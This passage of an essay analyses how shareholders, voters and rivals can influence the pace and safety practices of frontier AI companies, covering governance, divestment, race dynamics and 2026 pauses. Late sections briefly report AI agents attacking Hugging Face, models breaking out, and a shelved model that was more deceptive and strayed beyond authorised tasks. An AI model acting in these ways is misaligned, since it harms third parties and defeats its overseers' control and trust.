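Public shareholders may have more influence in court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects against shareholders' profits. Its mission is to build advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance these interests if they together own $2 million of its shares. Two hundred people with $10,000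 each would qualify. They would probably lose, because directors meet this duty by making any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. But a suit that survived the first stage could reveal internal documents.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

Investors have even less say over who runs OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove all the directors of the business. Microsoft got about 27% of the shares but no such power.

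OpenAI's restructuring needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, and they attached conditions. On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

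Members of the public had some influence over this outcome. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Former employees, academics and charities wrote to the two attorneys general to object, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan, saying it had done so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general. Given the timing and OpenAI's stated reason, the campaign deserves some credit. The attorneys general probably deserve more, since they could have gone to court. Elon Musk was also already suing to block the change. A resident of either state has a better chance of affecting OpenAI's structure by sending the attorney general a well-argued letter than by buying shares in one of OpenAI's investors.

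### Owning shares through a fund or pension

Most people who own shares in AI companies hold them through an index fund or a pension. The fund is the legal shareholder, so its manager normally votes the shares. BlackRock's funds held about 357 million of Alphabet's votes, according to the company's latest filing.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street now let investors in some of their funds influence those votes, an arrangement known as voting choice or pass-through voting. An investor usually picks a policy from a short menu, such as following the board's recommendations or those of an adviser that favours environmental and social proposals. The manager votes that investor's portion of the fund accordingly. The investor can't normally choose how to vote on a particular AI proposal.

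Choosing a voting policy takes a few minutes and is free, but it has a tiny effect. At prices from the end of 2025, $10,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 included about $300 of Alphabet's Class A shares, or roughly one vote out of 14.2 billion. If a million people with that much invested all chose the same policy, they would direct 0.007% of Alphabet's votes. Convincing BlackRock to change its default policy would move about 357 times as many votes.

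Pension members may do better by approaching the people who run their fund. Some public pension funds let members elect trustees, including six of the 13 board members at CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees. Pension funds can also file shareholder proposals. The proposal on AI oversight at Alphabet came from the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. A member who persuades a fund to file has far more influence than they would have by investing their own savings, though the founders can still vote the proposal down.

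### Whether selling does more

A shareholder who can't win a vote can still sell, but the company usually loses no money because another investor buys the shares. Selling can hurt the company only by lowering its share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares. Economists call this expense the cost of capital, meaning the return investors demand for supplying money.

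In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated how much this cost rises when some investors refuse to hold certain shares. The remaining investors have to hold more of those shares than they otherwise would, and they want a slightly higher return for the extra risk. In a simplified version of the model, where the shunned shares are about as volatile as the market, the increase is

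$$\Delta r = m \times w \times \frac{g}{1-g} \times (1-\rho^2)$$

Here m is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, w is the shunned companies' fraction of the market, g is the fraction of all invested wealth that belongs to investors who refuse to hold those companies, and ρ is the correlation between the shunned companies' returns and those of other companies.

If investors holding 2% of all wealth sell their shares in AI companies, those companies' cost of capital rises by about 0.005 percentage points. This assumes that AI companies make up 20% of the market, that shares are expected to return 6 percentage points a year more than safe assets, and that the correlation between returns on AI shares and the rest of the market is 0.9. A company that had raised $100 billion would have to earn about $5 million a year more to satisfy its investors, which would not stop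 it from building a data centre. Even if investors with half of all wealth sold, the increase would be only 0.23 points. Berk and van Binsbergen also estimated an effect below 0.005 points for socially conscious investing, and concluded that investors should keep their shares and use their votes.

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $1 billion and be worth $3 billion to everybody else. A shareholder with a millionth of the company would lose $1,000 if it passed, while society as a whole would gain $2 billion. That shareholder should vote for it even if they value a stranger's dollar at only a millionth of their own. Selling the shares works less well because less concerned investors buy them at a small discount, which offsets most of the effect.

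The argument depends on shareholders who spread their money over many companies and whose votes count. At Alphabet, the founders hold the deciding votes, but they haven't spread their money this way and have the most to lose from such a measure. Page owns at least 3.2% of the company, so the same measure would cost him at least $32 million. Shareholders also have to agree that the measure is worth $3 billion to others, and agreeing on this is much harder for the risks of future AI than for a factory's pollution.

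Selling shares in a company like Alphabet may still make sense for someone who doesn't want to profit from its work. It just isn't a good way to change that work. (Declining to buy newly issued shares does withhold money from the company, but only if nobody else buys them.)

### How Engine No. 1 won at ExxonMobil

Small shareholders sometimes win. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, nominated four candidates for the oil company's 12-member board, arguing that Exxon was unprepared for a decline in demand for oil. Shareholders elected three of them. The fund's stake was worth about $40 million, far more than an ordinary saver would own, but far too small to decide the vote. It won because BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and several large pension funds backed some or all of its candidates.

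Several conditions made this possible. Each Exxon share carried one vote, and the result was binding because shareholders were electing directors rather than making a request. The company had lost $22 billion in 2020 after years of poor returns, so investors who cared only about money had a reason to want change. The fund's candidates had experience in the energy industry, which made them hard to dismiss as campaigners.

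The result changed Exxon less than many supporters hoped. The company set a target of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but in 2023 it agreed to buy another oil producer, Pioneer, for about $60 billion. In 2024 it sued two investors that had filed a climate proposal.

The most important condition for a campaign like Engine No. 1's is one vote per share, which Alphabet and Meta lack. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a trust or foundation picks most or all of the directors. Alphabet's investors also have little reason to be unhappy, since its profit rose by 32% in 2025 to $132 billion. Amazon and Microsoft do have one vote per share, so such a campaign could in principle succeed there. It would first have to convince the large fund managers that changing how the company develops AI would make their clients richer, or at least no poorer.

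## Whether rivals cancel what one company concedes

If a campaign persuades a frontier company to slow down or turn away a customer, its rivals may take its place. Critics can raise this objection against every kind of pressure, because a subscriber's money, an engineer's skills and a Pentagon contract can all go to another developer. If the critics are right, rivals cancel nearly all of any concession, however large (an offset close to 1), and a citizen has almost no leverage over the industry.

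### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Axios described the AI race in July 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by going its own way even though both would do better by cooperating. With invented payoffs, company A's first, the dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing either way. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which uses a similar table, warns that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

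The table shows why a company resists pressure to slow down alone, but not that slowing down alone achieves nothing. B races whatever A does, so A's restraint doesn't make B go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of competing labs in which, when one lab holds back, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

A rule that binds every lab reduces risk much more in that model. When labs race, the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Imposing a 25% safety share on all of them lowers it to 53.6%, and full coordination lowers it to 4.1%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model leaves out income from customers, which gives real companies another reason to hurry.

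Fear of losing seems to matter as well as the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. In a game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from the same researchers, the unsafe choice earns 1.4 more per round whatever the opponent does, but it adds to the risk of a later setback. In the experiment, participants' unsafe choices depended not only on their appetite for risk but also on how they had started, what their opponent did and whether they feared falling behind. If executives behave the same way, visible restraint at one company might slightly reduce that fear at the others.

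### When the dilemma fails

A law can change the payoffs. If a regulator fines any company 3 points for racing, racing earns 2 against a rival that holds back and −2 against one that races. Holding back still earns 3 and 0, so it is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither company has to trust the other. When legislators turn a concession into law, rivals therefore offset very little of it inside that jurisdiction.

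Companies that expect to compete for years may hold back without a law requiring it. A company that breaks a truce gains 2 points once, then loses 2 in every later round if its rival races from then on. The company is no better off overall for breaking the truce if each round has at least a 50% chance of leading to another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two profit-seeking firms, also finds that the threat of racing later can keep both slow now. The threat only works if each firm can see what the other is doing and there is a later round. A company that expects self-improving AI to give the winner a permanent lead has little reason to fear retaliation.

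Some concessions cost too little to create a dilemma. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators need offices, badges and laptops, which are a trivial expense for a company with billions in quarterly revenue. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and within three weeks six companies had signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluators.

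Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes its rivals race too. He adds that a company can set an example while in second place.

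### How far behind the rivals are

The leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", in Amodei's words, and which one leads depends on the test. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in November 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. OpenAI's model scored 100% on a setup adapted for it.

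Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Chinese developers also make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In December, these were still some months behind the leading models. Once an open-weight model matches a capability, a company can't keep that capability from the public by withdrawing it from its own models, because downloaded copies can't be recalled.

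The gap in computing capacity looks larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Anthropic also argued in 2026 that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power, though it was making a case for keeping that lead. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers could continue at their own pace but would struggle to expand quickly enough to replace the lost work.

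### Offset for pace, safety practice and permitted use

For pace, what matters is when any company first reaches a given level of ability. If the leader delays by six weeks but is only four weeks ahead, a rival gets there two weeks before the leader does, and the world gains four weeks. Nobody can cancel a delay shorter than the lead. If rivals neither speed up nor slow down in response, the offset works out as follows:

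| Who slows down | Lead over the next developer | Delay | Time the world gains | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, level with a rival | None | 6 weeks | None | 100% |
| One company, slightly ahead | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 33% |
| All American companies | 7 months | 3 months | 3 months | 0% |
| All American companies | 7 months | 12 months | 7 months | 42% |

Rivals probably offset well over half of one company's delay, because the leading companies are close together. The true share may be somewhat lower than the table implies. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead "accelerates the field", and a leader that slows down gives the others less to catch up to.

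Safety practice has a much smaller offset. If Anthropic tests its models more thoroughly, OpenAI doesn't test its own less. Because the careful company releases models later, some of its customers may leave for a careless rival, but if a tenth of them leave, the offset is about a tenth. When other companies copy the practice, the offset is negative. Better practice at one company still doesn't prevent an accident at another, which limits V.

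How much rivals offset one company's limits on permitted uses depends on how many suppliers the customer needs. The Pentagon needed only one, and OpenAI and then Google accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. For someone who wanted the military to go without such tools, the offset was probably above 90%. It was lower for the surveillance clause because OpenAI tightened its own terms. Rivals may also offset less of a ban on a use that tempts only casual users, since many of them won't bother to find another model.

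### Who held back in 2026, and why

OpenAI's August training pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Altman had already said in July that the breach had forced the company to pause training, so OpenAI may have paused more than once. Anthropic also took steps to pause while it investigated its own models' break-outs. Nolan attributes both companies' pauses partly to growing concern, including the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", so staff deserve a little of the credit, though the incidents were the main cause.

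Neither company clearly gained on the other during these pauses, because both had the same problem at about the same time. OpenAI's August pause lasted less than four weeks, ending on 28 August when the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its best public model.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI probably did shelve the model because of its own tests, since a company has little to gain by inventing a reason like that.

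Public attention had nonetheless made a bad release riskier for OpenAI. Coxon's resignation was three weeks old, and the next day the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

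On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay. The company had moved pretraining of its next models from November to January, at least six weeks later. Anthropic wants the time to improve alignment and to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

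The decision seems to have come from Anthropic's leaders, who were asking Congress for a law at the time and wanted to show they meant it. At the rate of progress METR estimated, the length of task a model can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks. Rivals showed no sign of waiting. Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement a day earlier, as Constantin noted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

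### What the chief executives proposed

In January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing AI down was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). By June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were asking for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In early September, Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

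Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all endorsed the general idea, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The firm commitments were much narrower:

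| Step | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic will do it alone | OpenAI will follow |
| Shared limits on pace in democracies | Depends on the other companies, and sometimes on an antitrust exemption | Wants to coordinate with rivals, but says safety work needn't wait for a law or an exemption |
| International limits | Depends on China's cooperation and on ways to check compliance | Wants an international body that can slow development |

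Altman also told Fortune he would have no problem telling investors that safety measures had cost them money. Amodei went further in his November essay than in his first, asking for a federal law with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future ones. But he still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

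The second step is legally risky because antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Nine days after the essay came out, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Only a government can remove both this legal risk and the risk that a company slowing down alone will lose its lead.

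Some critics doubted the companies' motives for proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and argued against letting the industry regulate itself. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern. Anthropic's six-week delay partly answers that challenge, though it is short and the company can end it at any time.

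### The administration's resistance

Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. According to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that wouldn't happen. He conceded that the government could add guardrails.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but it does not call for a slowdown. Trump called it "morally binding", which means a company can break it without legal penalty. Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". In the payoff table's terms, the accord may help make outside evaluators a norm, but it adds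 no fine for racing.

### If slowing down is the harm

Many people think slower frontier AI development would be worse for the world, and the harm they expect should be estimated with the same arithmetic. Some point to the people whom better medicine would save. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 7 million people die worldwide every six weeks. If AI will eventually prevent 1% of deaths, and a six-week delay in training postpones that by six weeks, about 70,000 people will die whom AI would otherwise have saved.

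Others worry more about China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump on this. Amodei accepts part of the argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over authoritarian states allows, which is the limit in the last row of the offset table. But he thinks going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little advantage. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it may shrink the lead it is meant to protect.

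For someone who thinks delay is harmful, V is negative and offset is welcome, because a rival that fills the gap undoes some of the damage. People who want AI sooner can also succeed by persuading one leading company, while those who want it later usually have to bind several. If the leader speeds up by six weeks, the frontier arrives six weeks earlier and no rival can undo that, but if it slows down by six weeks, the frontier is delayed by at most its lead over the nearest rival.
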